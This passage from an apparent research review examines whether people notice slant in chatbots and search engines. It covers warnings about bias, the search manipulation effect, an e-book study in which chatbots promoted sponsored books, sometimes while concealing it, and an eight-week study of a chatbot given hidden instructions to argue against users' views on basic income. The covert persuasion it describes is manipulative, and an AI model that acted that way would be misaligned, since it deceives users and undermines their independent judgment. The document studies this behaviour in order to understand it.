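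He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a party cue by having 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that leaned left or right. People saw examples of the outlets each chatbot relied on, such as The Guardian or Breitbart, and the citations were blue for left-leaning sources and red for right-leaning ones. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true headlines rose, even when the chatbot leaned the opposite way from the user. The chatbot's politics made a difference only for true headlines that were distant from the user's politics, which gained less trust when the chatbot was distant too.

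So people don't necessarily reject what a chatbot tells them just because it belongs to the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison did more than label the chatbot; they warned people outright that its answers might be slanted against them. The study by He and colleagues also asked about true or false headlines, for which users can look at the evidence, and people may be more open to correction on a fact than on a policy.

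### Almost no direct evidence on community norms

These experiments vary which side a chatbot appears to be on, but they don't vary what the people around a reader treat as normal. To test a community norm directly, researchers would have to tell people how members of their own group judge a chatbot's balance, or let a group discuss the chatbot's answers before each member rates them. No published experiment appears to have done either and then measured whether people noticed slant.

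*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) comes fairly close. One of its groups, with 857 people, saw AI search answers together with social feedback on how helpful they were. That feedback doesn't measure balance, since a community may find an answer very helpful because it supports what everyone there already thinks.

The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study resemble what partisans hear from their leaders, but they came from researchers and didn't mention what other Republicans or Democrats believed. The study can show how people respond to an accusation of bias, which is one way a norm might spread, but not whether they adopt their community's idea of the middle.

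Partisan norms about AI may also have been weak when researchers collected much of this evidence. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, which used a US panel from 2023 to 2025, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that AI science was less politicised. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. A warning may have a larger effect while opinions are unsettled than after everybody has heard the accusation many times.

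Some communities now have their own chatbots, and members could misjudge which way they lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. The chatbot cited a handful of conservative outlets, but its answers scored as liberal on both dimensions of the Political Compass Test. A user who judged its slant by its owner or sources would get the direction wrong, at least according to that rather crude test.

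A better experiment on norms could use real survey results. Researchers could tell some Republicans what share of Republicans think ChatGPT leans left, and tell others what share think it is neutral. Random assignment would make the groups' prior opinions similar on average, so if they then judged the same left-leaning, balanced and right-leaning answers differently, the cause would be what they had learned about their party.

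### A warning about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand's warning, which reduced persuasion by about 48%, told people that chatbots can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. It didn't mention a political party. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 then argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against people's views unless they started near the middle.

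In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This made almost no difference, as the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and the more specific one by 3.5. People may not need this information in advance, because when a chatbot disagrees with them, they can see which way it is arguing from its first reply.

Comparing the 48% with DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% is misleading, because a warning can have a large percentage effect simply because the chatbot wasn't moving people very far. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced persuasion by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and a little over 3 in the other. DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning reduced the shift by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4, which would be 8.5 points out of 100, though the two scales aren't really equivalent.

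Wording probably explains why this warning worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about bias in general did nothing. Their message was closer to reassurance than to a warning. It described chatbots as designed to give balanced responses, mentioned companies' efforts to reduce bias, and advised people to treat the answers as helpful tools. Orchinik and Rand, by contrast, told people that the chatbot might be trying to change their minds.

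Telling people that a text comes from an AI doesn't give them the same reason for suspicion as telling them that the AI is biased. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label credited an AI or a human expert, and most people believed the labels.

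People who think they understand AI aren't necessarily less influenced by it either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended, while an AI assistant argued against it. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more. The study didn't randomise AI literacy, so heavy users may be both more confident in their understanding of AI and more used to taking a chatbot's advice. Still, the result is a reason not to equate a short warning about persuasion with general knowledge of AI.

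Orchinik and Rand also measured trust in generative AI, which fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 compared with the control group. The drop wasn't significant, and they take this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. This is weak evidence, because everyone in their experiments talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Someone might trust AI as much as before and still discount a balanced answer that came straight after the warning. Testing that would require giving the same warning to people who then use a balanced chatbot.

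### A warning about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about a chatbot that took people's side in a real quarrel. All 2,610 participants used the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o and saw one of three banners or no banner. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect. The other two said that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

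These two banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, depending on the kind of trust, and made people less likely to want to use it again. But people felt just as understood and validated, and neither banner significantly changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The contrast with Orchinik and Rand is less sharp than it looks. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to accept that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 SD. For how right people felt, the estimated improvements were 0.08 and 0.09 SD, but the confidence intervals reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a meaningful benefit can't be ruled out. For making amends, only the more severe banner met the rule for having no meaningful benefit.

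An improvement of 0.09 SD could even offset a sizeable share of the chatbot's influence. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot made people feel 1.03 points more in the right than one that took the other side. If a balanced chatbot would have fallen midway between the two, sycophancy accounts for about half a point. That is 0.3 SD if people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the banners would then have removed nearly 30% of sycophancy's effect. This calculation is rough, and the true reduction could be zero, but the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

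Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why a banner might fail. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the banners didn't change. People may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Or the warning may make them feel that they now understand the system, and so more comfortable relying on it. The first explanation fits the unchanged ratings best, although they would also be unchanged if most people had stopped paying attention to the banner.

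The experiment can't show whether the banners would also have damaged trust in a good adviser, because nobody used a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic.

### Why some warnings reduce influence

A warning doesn't seem to need to name an enemy to work. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results seem to suggest otherwise, since their party warnings worked and the message that named no side didn't. But Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion without naming an enemy, while Liu and colleagues named a rival country with no clear effect. If hostility made warnings work, they should also work best on people who most dislike the other party, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant sign of that. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that Americans with a defensive, inflated pride in their national group were less persuaded, but about equally so whichever country the chatbot supposedly came from. Both experiments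 might have missed modest differences like these.

Whether a warning works may depend more on whether people already disagree with the chatbot. In the experiments where warnings clearly worked, the chatbot argued against what people believed. They had objections ready, and the warning gave them a reason to use them. A sycophantic chatbot gives its user nothing to object to, and a person who remembers the banner may still conclude that this time the chatbot is right. The co-writing experiment, where warnings failed, also fits this explanation, because writers mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention a study in which warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions, so the failure isn't limited to personal quarrels.

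This is the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it properly. The experiments also differ in their wording, topics and measures of influence. Researchers could give all participants Orchinik and Rand's warning and then randomly assign them to a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could also check in their existing co-writing data whether the warning helped writers who had disagreed with the assistant beforehand.

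The remaining possibility is that a warning only makes people more willing to *report* bias. In the reference-point model, this corresponds to a lower criterion. Suppose a reader's reference point is 0 and their criterion is 1.5. A general warning might lower the criterion to 1.0 in both directions, while a warning about left-wing bias might lower it only for answers that seem too far left. The reader would then report slant at the following rates.

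| Warning | Left-leaning text (s = −1) | Balanced text (s = 0) | Right-leaning text (s = +1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 13% | 31% |
| Bias in general | 52% | 32% | 52% |
| Left-wing bias | 51% | 23% | 33% |

The general warning also increases false alarms about the balanced text, as in the first section's example. The warning about left-wing bias does too, though it hardly affects complaints about the right-leaning text.

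A lower criterion for calling a chatbot biased could explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' banners changed ratings more clearly than influence. It can't fully explain the other two experiments, where people's opinions moved less. But the warnings in those experiments could have made people resist the chatbot and also made them quicker to call a balanced one biased. None of the three experiments included a balanced chatbot, so none can show how many of the reports of bias would have been false alarms.

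Lin and Zhang did compare good and bad information, though they tested a label rather than a warning. They showed 433 people correct and false science texts, with and without a notice that AI had written them. The notice made the correct texts seem less credible and the false ones more credible, so people became worse at telling them apart. The study measured credibility rather than slant, and the notice didn't tell readers what to look for. But the result shows that making people more suspicious of AI doesn't necessarily help them judge which texts to distrust.

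## Hidden promotion in search rankings and shopping chatbots

Partisans can miss slant because they agree with it, but people can also miss it when choosing between two unfamiliar politicians or five unfamiliar novels. In studies of search engines and, more recently, shopping chatbots, usually only a minority of participants noticed anything wrong.

### Biased search rankings

A search engine can favour one side just by listing that side's pages first. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested how much this influences voters. In their usual experiment, people read short, neutral biographies of two candidates and say whom they would vote for. They then spend up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine and vote again. Everyone can open the same 30 pages, but some people see the pages favouring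 one candidate first, while a control group sees pages for the two sides in alternating order.

The researchers ask people whether anything about the results "bothered" them, then search the written replies for words such as "biased" or "skewed". They avoid asking directly about bias because they think a leading question would inflate the number of people who report it. This method misses anyone who saw the slant but didn't mind it, though false alarms seem rare. In one later experiment, none of the 58 people who saw balanced results reported bias.

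*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with British candidates, and 8.1% of people noticed the slant. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) replicated it with issues instead of candidates, and far more people noticed: 38.2% for artificial intelligence, 50.3% for fracking and 28.6% for whether people are born gay. One-sided arguments about an issue may be easier to recognise than a one-sided picture of a foreign politician. Only 5.5% noticed in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), where a search engine was one of three platforms that shared a slant.

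The researchers measure influence as the percentage increase in the number of people backing the favoured side. The increase was 39.0% in the 2017 experiment and 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the replication. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds up the effects of favouring each candidate in turn, so it exaggerates how many people a search engine could move. If 100 voters start evenly split, a 39% increase turns 50 supporters into about 70. About 20 people have changed sides, although the winning margin is 39 points. Zweig also notes that the original study ran only one test during a real election, in India, where the favoured candidate gained only 2% to 4% of participants. The often-quoted figure of 80%, Zweig adds, comes from one of many subgroups the researchers checked.

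All these experiments come from the same research programme. Epstein, a former editor in chief of Psychology Today, runs the nonprofit institute behind them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). The 2024 replication is therefore not independent, and its data date from March 2016. The fiercest dispute is over whether Google has really shifted millions of votes. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms in the news, told PolitiFact in 2019 that the paper behind that estimate gave too little information to judge it, and Google called the claim inaccurate. The experiments can't settle this because they show only what a biased ranking could do.

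### Whether those who noticed moved less

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to an answer box, which gives a single answer above the search results, and a simulated voice assistant, which answered one, four or six questions about the candidates. Both formats resemble a chatbot's reply. The table compares people who noticed the slant with people who didn't. "Shift" is the percentage increase in supporters of the favoured candidate.

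| Source of the slant | Noticed | Shift among those who noticed | Shift among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search ranking (2017) | 8.1% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Search ranking (2022) | 19.7% | 68.8% | 39.5% |
| Answer box above balanced results | 19.3% | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Four spoken answers | 23.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Six spoken answers | 40.7% | 63.3% | 67.4% |

(For the answer box, the article also gives the share who noticed as 12.5%.)

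When search rankings were biased, people who noticed the bias shifted further toward the favoured candidate than people who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that everyday searches for simple facts teach people to trust whatever comes first, so they take a ranking that favours a candidate as a sign that the candidate is better. A single answer doesn't have that authority, and people who see that it is slanted can discount it. Alternatively, people who open more pages may both see more of the slant and take in more of the favoured side's arguments, in which case noticing wouldn't have caused the larger shift.

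Some of the difference arises because the researchers divide the shift by the number of people who backed the favoured candidate at the start, so the same movement produces a larger percentage in a group with few initial supporters. In the 2022 ranking experiment, the percentages imply that 16 of the 41 people who noticed backed the favoured candidate at the start and 27 did at the end. That is a net gain of 27% of the group, compared with 20% among those who didn't notice, a much smaller gap than the one between 68.8% and 39.5%. For the four spoken answers, the same conversion gives 14% for people who noticed and 36% for people who didn't, so those who noticed clearly moved less.

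### Five ways to promote an e-book

A chatbot can promote an item both by placing it first and by how it describes it. Salvi and colleagues compared these two kinds of promotion in their e-book experiment, which had 2,012 American participants and a catalogue of 5,495 books. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and readers had no reason to favour them.

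In the first condition, people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books at the top. In the other four, they used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the second condition, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described it neutrally. In the third, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. In the fourth, it did the same, but the researchers warned people beforehand and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored". In the fifth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

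Afterwards, everyone answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones the system seemed to favour.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
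| Chat, sponsored first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point increase in sponsored choices wasn't significant, and people reported bias about equally often. Persuasion made a large difference with all five models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

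The stakes were low, however. After choosing, people could swap their book for one dollar, and about two-thirds did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Those who swapped probably didn't care much which book they had chosen. People tend to hold political opinions more firmly than a preference among unfamiliar novels, so covert political persuasion may work differently.

### What the detection score counts

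A person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias gets zero. A low average can therefore come from people who noticed nothing or from people who suspected bias but couldn't identify the sponsored books. A group would score 18% if 18% of its members reported bias and named only sponsored books. It would also score 18% if 90% reported bias and then guessed at random, since a fifth of the books were sponsored. The first group would need to become more alert, while the second is already suspicious and needs better information.

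When the chatbot persuaded openly, most people who failed to identify the sponsored books had not noticed any bias. Only 22.3% of people reported bias, but 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias and 68.0% of their answers were right. But on the search page, the 11.7% who reported bias did hardly better than chance at naming the sponsored books.

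Asking people to name the promoted item is a better test of whether they noticed it than a yes-or-no question alone. About as many people reported bias when a chatbot concealed its persuasion (14.6%) as when it merely put sponsored books first (10.7%), and the difference isn't significant. But 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored when the persuasion was concealed, compared with 37.6% when sponsored books were only listed first. Many of those who reported concealed persuasion had evidently noticed actual promotion.

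A correct answer can still be luck. Someone with a vague suspicion might point to the book they had just chosen, which under open persuasion would be right 61.2% of the time. If everyone who didn't know had guessed this way, only about 11% of participants would have actually identified the promotion. If they had guessed at random, it would be about 17%. For concealed persuasion, the corresponding figures are 7% and 9%. The score also ignores omissions, so someone who saw four sponsored books and correctly named only one receives a perfect score.

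Everyone in the experiment used a system with sponsored books, so there is no true false-alarm rate. The closest substitute is the 10.7% detection rate for the chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Using that rate gives a d′ of about 0.5 for open persuasion, 0.2 for concealed persuasion and 1.0 for persuasion with labels. These values are probably a little too low, because some of the users counted as false alarms seem to have noticed the placement.

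### Why a label did less than an alert

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the "Sponsored" labels and the warning (55.5%) than without them (61.2%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1, so the labels and warning could still have removed as much as a third of the chatbot's influence. The researchers ran the labelled condition about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so small differences between the two groups of participants may also have affected the result.

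Alerts worked much better on search rankings. In the 2017 experiment, a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured cut the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%. When the researchers also marked which candidate each result favoured, the shift fell to 13.8%. About 22% of people reported bias with an alert, compared with 8.1% without one. With the simple banner, people who noticed the bias no longer shifted further than the rest (16.7% compared with 23.6%). The effect disappeared only when the ranking alternated between pages favouring each candidate.

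People who see an alert about a ranking learn what is wrong and can easily correct for it by looking further down the list. Those who saw the more detailed alert spent more time on lower-ranked pages. A "Sponsored" label discloses that somebody paid for a book's promotion, but not that the chatbot has exaggerated the book's merits or neglected the alternatives. It also doesn't give readers a fair description of the other books. Sometimes the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

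The last part of the shopping experiment supports this explanation. Salvi and colleagues told everyone about the promotion and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. Of those who had kept their book, about 15% in the labelled condition now gave it up, similar to the 17% in the unlabelled condition. If people had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, telling them about the promotion afterwards should have changed fewer minds. Most people still kept their book, though, so learning about the promotion doesn't necessarily make people regret their choice.

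About 60% of the people who saw the labels said they noticed no bias, perhaps because they didn't count sponsorship as bias. It would be better to ask everyone, including those who see no bias, which books the chatbot promoted most. People who answer correctly but still say there was no bias have noticed the promotion and found it acceptable.

### Less notice, less influence

Concealing the promotion made it harder to detect but also less effective. Compared with the search page, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 38.8 points and concealed persuasion raised them by 18.3. The detection score also fell by about half, from 17.9% with open persuasion to 9.5% with concealed persuasion. Both versions therefore produced roughly two extra sponsored choices for each person who correctly identified the promotion.

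Open persuasion probably influenced more people without their noticing than concealed persuasion did, simply because it influenced so many more people overall. A regulator who looked only for deliberate concealment could therefore miss the larger problem. Under open persuasion, the chatbot must have changed the choices of at least 38.8% of people, but only 22.3% reported any bias, so at least 16.5% were influenced and reported none. For concealed persuasion, the minimum calculated the same way is only 3.7%. The true figures could be much higher in both cases.

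The chatbot's descriptions of the books help explain why it was less persuasive when it hid its purpose. When persuading openly, it praised sponsored books lavishly and tied them to the reader's tastes, but it also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. The doubts and flat descriptions had the strongest statistical link to sponsored choices, though this is only a correlation because the chatbot adapted its approach to each conversation. When told to conceal its purpose, the chatbot did less of all this, and changes in its approach accounted for about 57% of the lost influence. The same behaviour may therefore both persuade people and reveal the promotion.

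Flat descriptions are slant by omission. A shopper can see that the chatbot praises one book, but not what it might have said in favour of another. To find out, the shopper would need another description of the same books.

Slanted answers can become less noticeable without losing influence. In the voice-assistant experiment, Epstein and colleagues gave some people four answers that all favoured one candidate, and others three such answers and one that favoured the opponent. Only 5.1% of the second group reported bias, compared with 23.5% of the first, but the shift towards the favoured candidate was almost the same (59.2% and 59.5%). When people heard six answers, including one for the opponent cut the share who reported bias from 40.7% to 7.1%, but also cut the shift from 65.8% to 50.0%. People seem to take an occasional point for the other side as a sign of balance, even when the overall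 slant remains strong.

### A shop or an adviser

People expect a shop to promote its stock and an adviser to put their interests first. A shopping chatbot resembles both. It takes the place of the shop's search box, but it asks about people's tastes and recommends books as a friend or librarian might. Shoppers who think of it as a salesperson may notice the promotion but not think it worth calling bias, while those who think of it as an adviser may not look for promotion, so both groups would answer "no" when asked about bias.

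Salvi and colleagues didn't test these expectations. They asked people how much they trusted AI recommendations, how comfortable they felt with AI assistants, and whether they worried that AI influenced their decisions, but not whether they expected the chatbot to serve the shop or the buyer. The comparison between the search page and the chatbot doesn't answer that question either, because the researchers changed the whole interface and kept the chatbot's descriptions neutral.

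In a direct test, researchers would give people identical recommendations and randomly tell some that they came from a retailer's sales assistant and others that they came from an independent adviser. If the sales-assistant group names the promoted books just as well but reports less bias, expecting a sales pitch has raised their criterion for reporting bias. If that group names more of the promoted books correctly, expecting a sales pitch has made them better at detecting one.

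This expectation could also be a community norm that is still forming. Salvi and colleagues note that companies earlier described advertising in chatbots as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", but are already putting advertising into AI products. The researchers think people may get better at detecting promotion as they learn that chatbots do it. But people could also get used to it and stop mentioning it, as many presumably have with sponsored search results. To tell a norm from a personal expectation, researchers could ask shoppers what they expect of a chatbot and what they think most other shoppers regard as normal. They could then tell a random half what other shoppers actually said and see whether that changes how many report bias, how many can name the promoted books, or both.

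## Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Salvi and colleagues' shoppers came to choose a book, so the chatbot always had a chance to promote one. A political slant in an everyday assistant can influence only the people who talk to it about politics. Most experiments on AI persuasion avoid this problem by paying people to discuss a chosen topic. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, in such conversations, AI persuaded people more effectively than even champion debaters. Velez and colleagues instead built a chatbot for everyday use, let people get used to it, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on one policy for eight weeks.

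### The platform and the first four weeks

The platform had most of what people expect from a commercial chatbot, including web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, but participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5, and 28% did so at least once. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences.

The researchers emailed about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand signed up (4,423 people), so the sample wasn't typical. Among those who went on to the main experiment, 51.5% were registered Democrats and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 39% and 72% of all voters in the three states.

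For four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This lead-in makes the experiment more realistic than most, because people may be less guarded with a familiar assistant than with one they first use in a survey.

Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

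- 1,106 people (the control group) kept using the ordinary chatbot.
- 1,422 people (the covert group) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey.

In that survey, the first two groups chatted about autumn instead. During the eight weeks, everyone could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

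### The hidden instruction

The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) as the policy, partly because it should be easy to change people's minds about it. Few Americans have thought much about UBI, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI. And UBI fits naturally into conversations about work, money or taxes, which people have more often than conversations about abortion or immigration.

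The chatbot had an instruction to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where this seemed natural. People who supported or opposed UBI got arguments for the other side, and the 99 people in the covert group with no clear opinion got arguments for a randomly chosen side. Someone asking how to budget after losing a job, for example, might have received ordinary advice and then a remark that regular payments to everyone would make such periods easier. A second AI model checked these remarks, and if one at the end of a reply seemed forced, the platform deleted the paragraph containing it before the user saw the reply.

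### A tenfold difference

Participants answered three questions about UBI at the start of the final survey and again after the chat. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved them towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude shift | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
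| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect only just passes the one-sided test the researchers had planned. The one-point change in the vote isn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks, which asked only one of the three questions, found no effect either.

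### Why eight weeks did so little

The simplest reason is that UBI rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After the first five weeks, only a third had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

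Low exposure accounts for only part of the difference, though. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of getting at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% who encountered UBI, because some mentions didn't clearly argue that side.) If only those arguments changed minds, then the whole effect came from about half the group, who must have moved about twice as far as the average:

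0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

Velez and colleagues give a more exact figure of 0.068 SD. So reaching everyone would have doubled the effect, but it would still have been less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Getting more of these arguments didn't seem to make people more likely to be persuaded. The researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added, to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

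The arguments may have been too short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat, and the user was there to talk about something else. In a separate experiment, the models did persuade people when they had a full conversation about UBI, moving them by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

Timing also matters because people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by then. Among the 24% of respondents who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those the covert persuasion reached. Among respondents who had given it an opening in the week before the survey, the effect was 0.059 SD. We would expect this pattern if the effect fades within days, but these people chose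 when to talk about money or work, so they may differ from the others.

The tenfold difference compares a fresh effect with one that had probably faded. A second survey planned for four weeks later would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The survey itself may also have inflated the effect of the open conversation, since people who answer the same questions before and after an obvious attempt to persuade them can guess what the researchers are looking for.

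### Social media, with the topic assigned

An earlier test on the same platform helps separate hidden persuasion from rare persuasion. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, omit the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

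The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect that the eight weeks had on attitudes to UBI. The chatbot didn't disclose its purpose in either case, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak UBI result. The obvious difference is that people in the social media test had a conversation about the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the topics differ and the researchers hadn't preregistered the social media test.

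The effect also faded slowly. It was still 0.10 SD after three weeks and between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks after that. By nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. If the effect of the open UBI conversation had faded at the same rate, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine. This rough estimate suggests that a single open conversation at the start of the eight weeks might not have changed people's views much more by the end than the covert arguments did.

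Participants who had used the slanted version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and their agreement stayed about 0.1 SD lower for eight weeks. People who think experts are divided will presumably expect a fair answer to reflect that division. A slanted chatbot might therefore change the standard by which its users judge its later answers, though nobody has tested this.

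This test came closer than the UBI experiment to how an assistant might mislead people who ask it about a subject, but the researchers report no measure of whether anyone noticed the slant.

### What people noticed

For UBI, the final survey asked everyone how strongly they agreed that the platform "felt biased" and that it "was trying to persuade" them. The covert group scored 0.120 SD higher than the control group on bias and 0.128 SD higher on persuasion. The differences between the open conversation and the chat about autumn were larger, at 1.28 SD for bias and 1.55 SD for persuasion.

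Unlike the writing-assistant experiments, this study had a control group that used an ordinary chatbot and answered the same questions. Any suspicion that people have of every chatbot, or that the question itself prompts, should be about equal in the two groups, so the difference in their answers is good evidence that some people noticed something. The researchers told participants at the outset that they might see persuasive information, but they told both groups, so the warning shouldn't explain the difference either.

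But a difference of 0.128 SD means that participants noticed very little. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the covert group would rate the chatbot as more persuasive than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For the open conversation, the figure is about 86%.

A small number of people may have noticed a lot. The average difference in "trying to persuade" was 0.131 points on the five-point scale. That could mean that everyone felt slightly more pushed, or that about one person in 15 rated the chatbot two points higher and nobody else noticed anything. Since only about half the group got a real argument, the second case would mean that roughly one in eight of those people noticed. The difference matters to a company because, in the second case, a few users have a definite complaint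 that they might take to a journalist.

### Influence for a given amount of notice

The covert chatbot was less persuasive than the open conversation and also much less noticeable. One way to compare them is to divide the attitude shift by the increase in perceived persuasion, a calculation that Velez and colleagues don't make:

covert: 0.034 / 0.128 ≈ 0.27

open: 0.36 / 1.55 ≈ 0.23

The figure is about 0.28 for both when perceived bias is used instead. By this measure, covert persuasion had hardly any more influence for the same amount of notice. Salvi and colleagues' results look similar, since open and concealed promotion each produced about two extra sponsored choices for every person who identified the promoted books. In both experiments, the covert chatbot was noticed less mainly because it persuaded less.

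These ratios are only roughly comparable. The covert group rated a platform they had used for three months, mostly for other things, while the other group rated one short conversation they had just finished, so a standard deviation may not mean the same thing in both ratings. The attitude shifts were also measured after different lengths of time, and if the covert effect had faded more than the memory of being pushed, the covert ratio would be too low. Most importantly, the covert shift could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.07 SD, which puts its ratio anywhere from zero to more than 0.5. The data neither show nor rule out that hiding persuasion makes it more efficient.

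### Only unwelcome arguments

Apart from the 99 people without a clear opinion, everyone in the covert group heard arguments against their own view. In the reference-point model, this kind of slant is the easiest to notice. The experiment didn't include slant toward people's own views. Velez and colleagues also don't break down their results on noticing by prior position, so the results don't show whether supporters of UBI noticed the arguments against it more often than opponents noticed the arguments for it.

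The chatbot's arguments against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits, while its arguments for UBI often mentioned no drawbacks. Arguments against UBI reached people in an average of 1.8 conversations, compared with 3.0 for arguments in favor. Opponents of UBI moved by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, but supporters moved further in the open conversation (0.42 compared with 0.22), so they weren't simply more stubborn. If opponents had also noticed more, this could have been because they heard more and blunter arguments, not because of what they believed.

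A company with an interest in UBI would presumably push all its users toward it. About 60% of the covert group already supported UBI, so most users would hear arguments they agreed with. The reference-point model predicts that such a campaign would attract fewer complaints than the one in the experiment. It might also win few new votes, because most users would already be supporters. Such arguments could still make supporters more certain or more willing to act, which is the kind of change Rathje and colleagues found with agreeable chatbots.

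The experiment is also a poor guide to community norms, partly because its topic, UBI, was chosen for being unpolarised. Few participants can have had a settled idea of what their friends or party would consider a balanced remark about it. Many communities do have such an idea about gun control, so people might notice even a single slanted sentence on that topic.

### Does covert influence limit itself?

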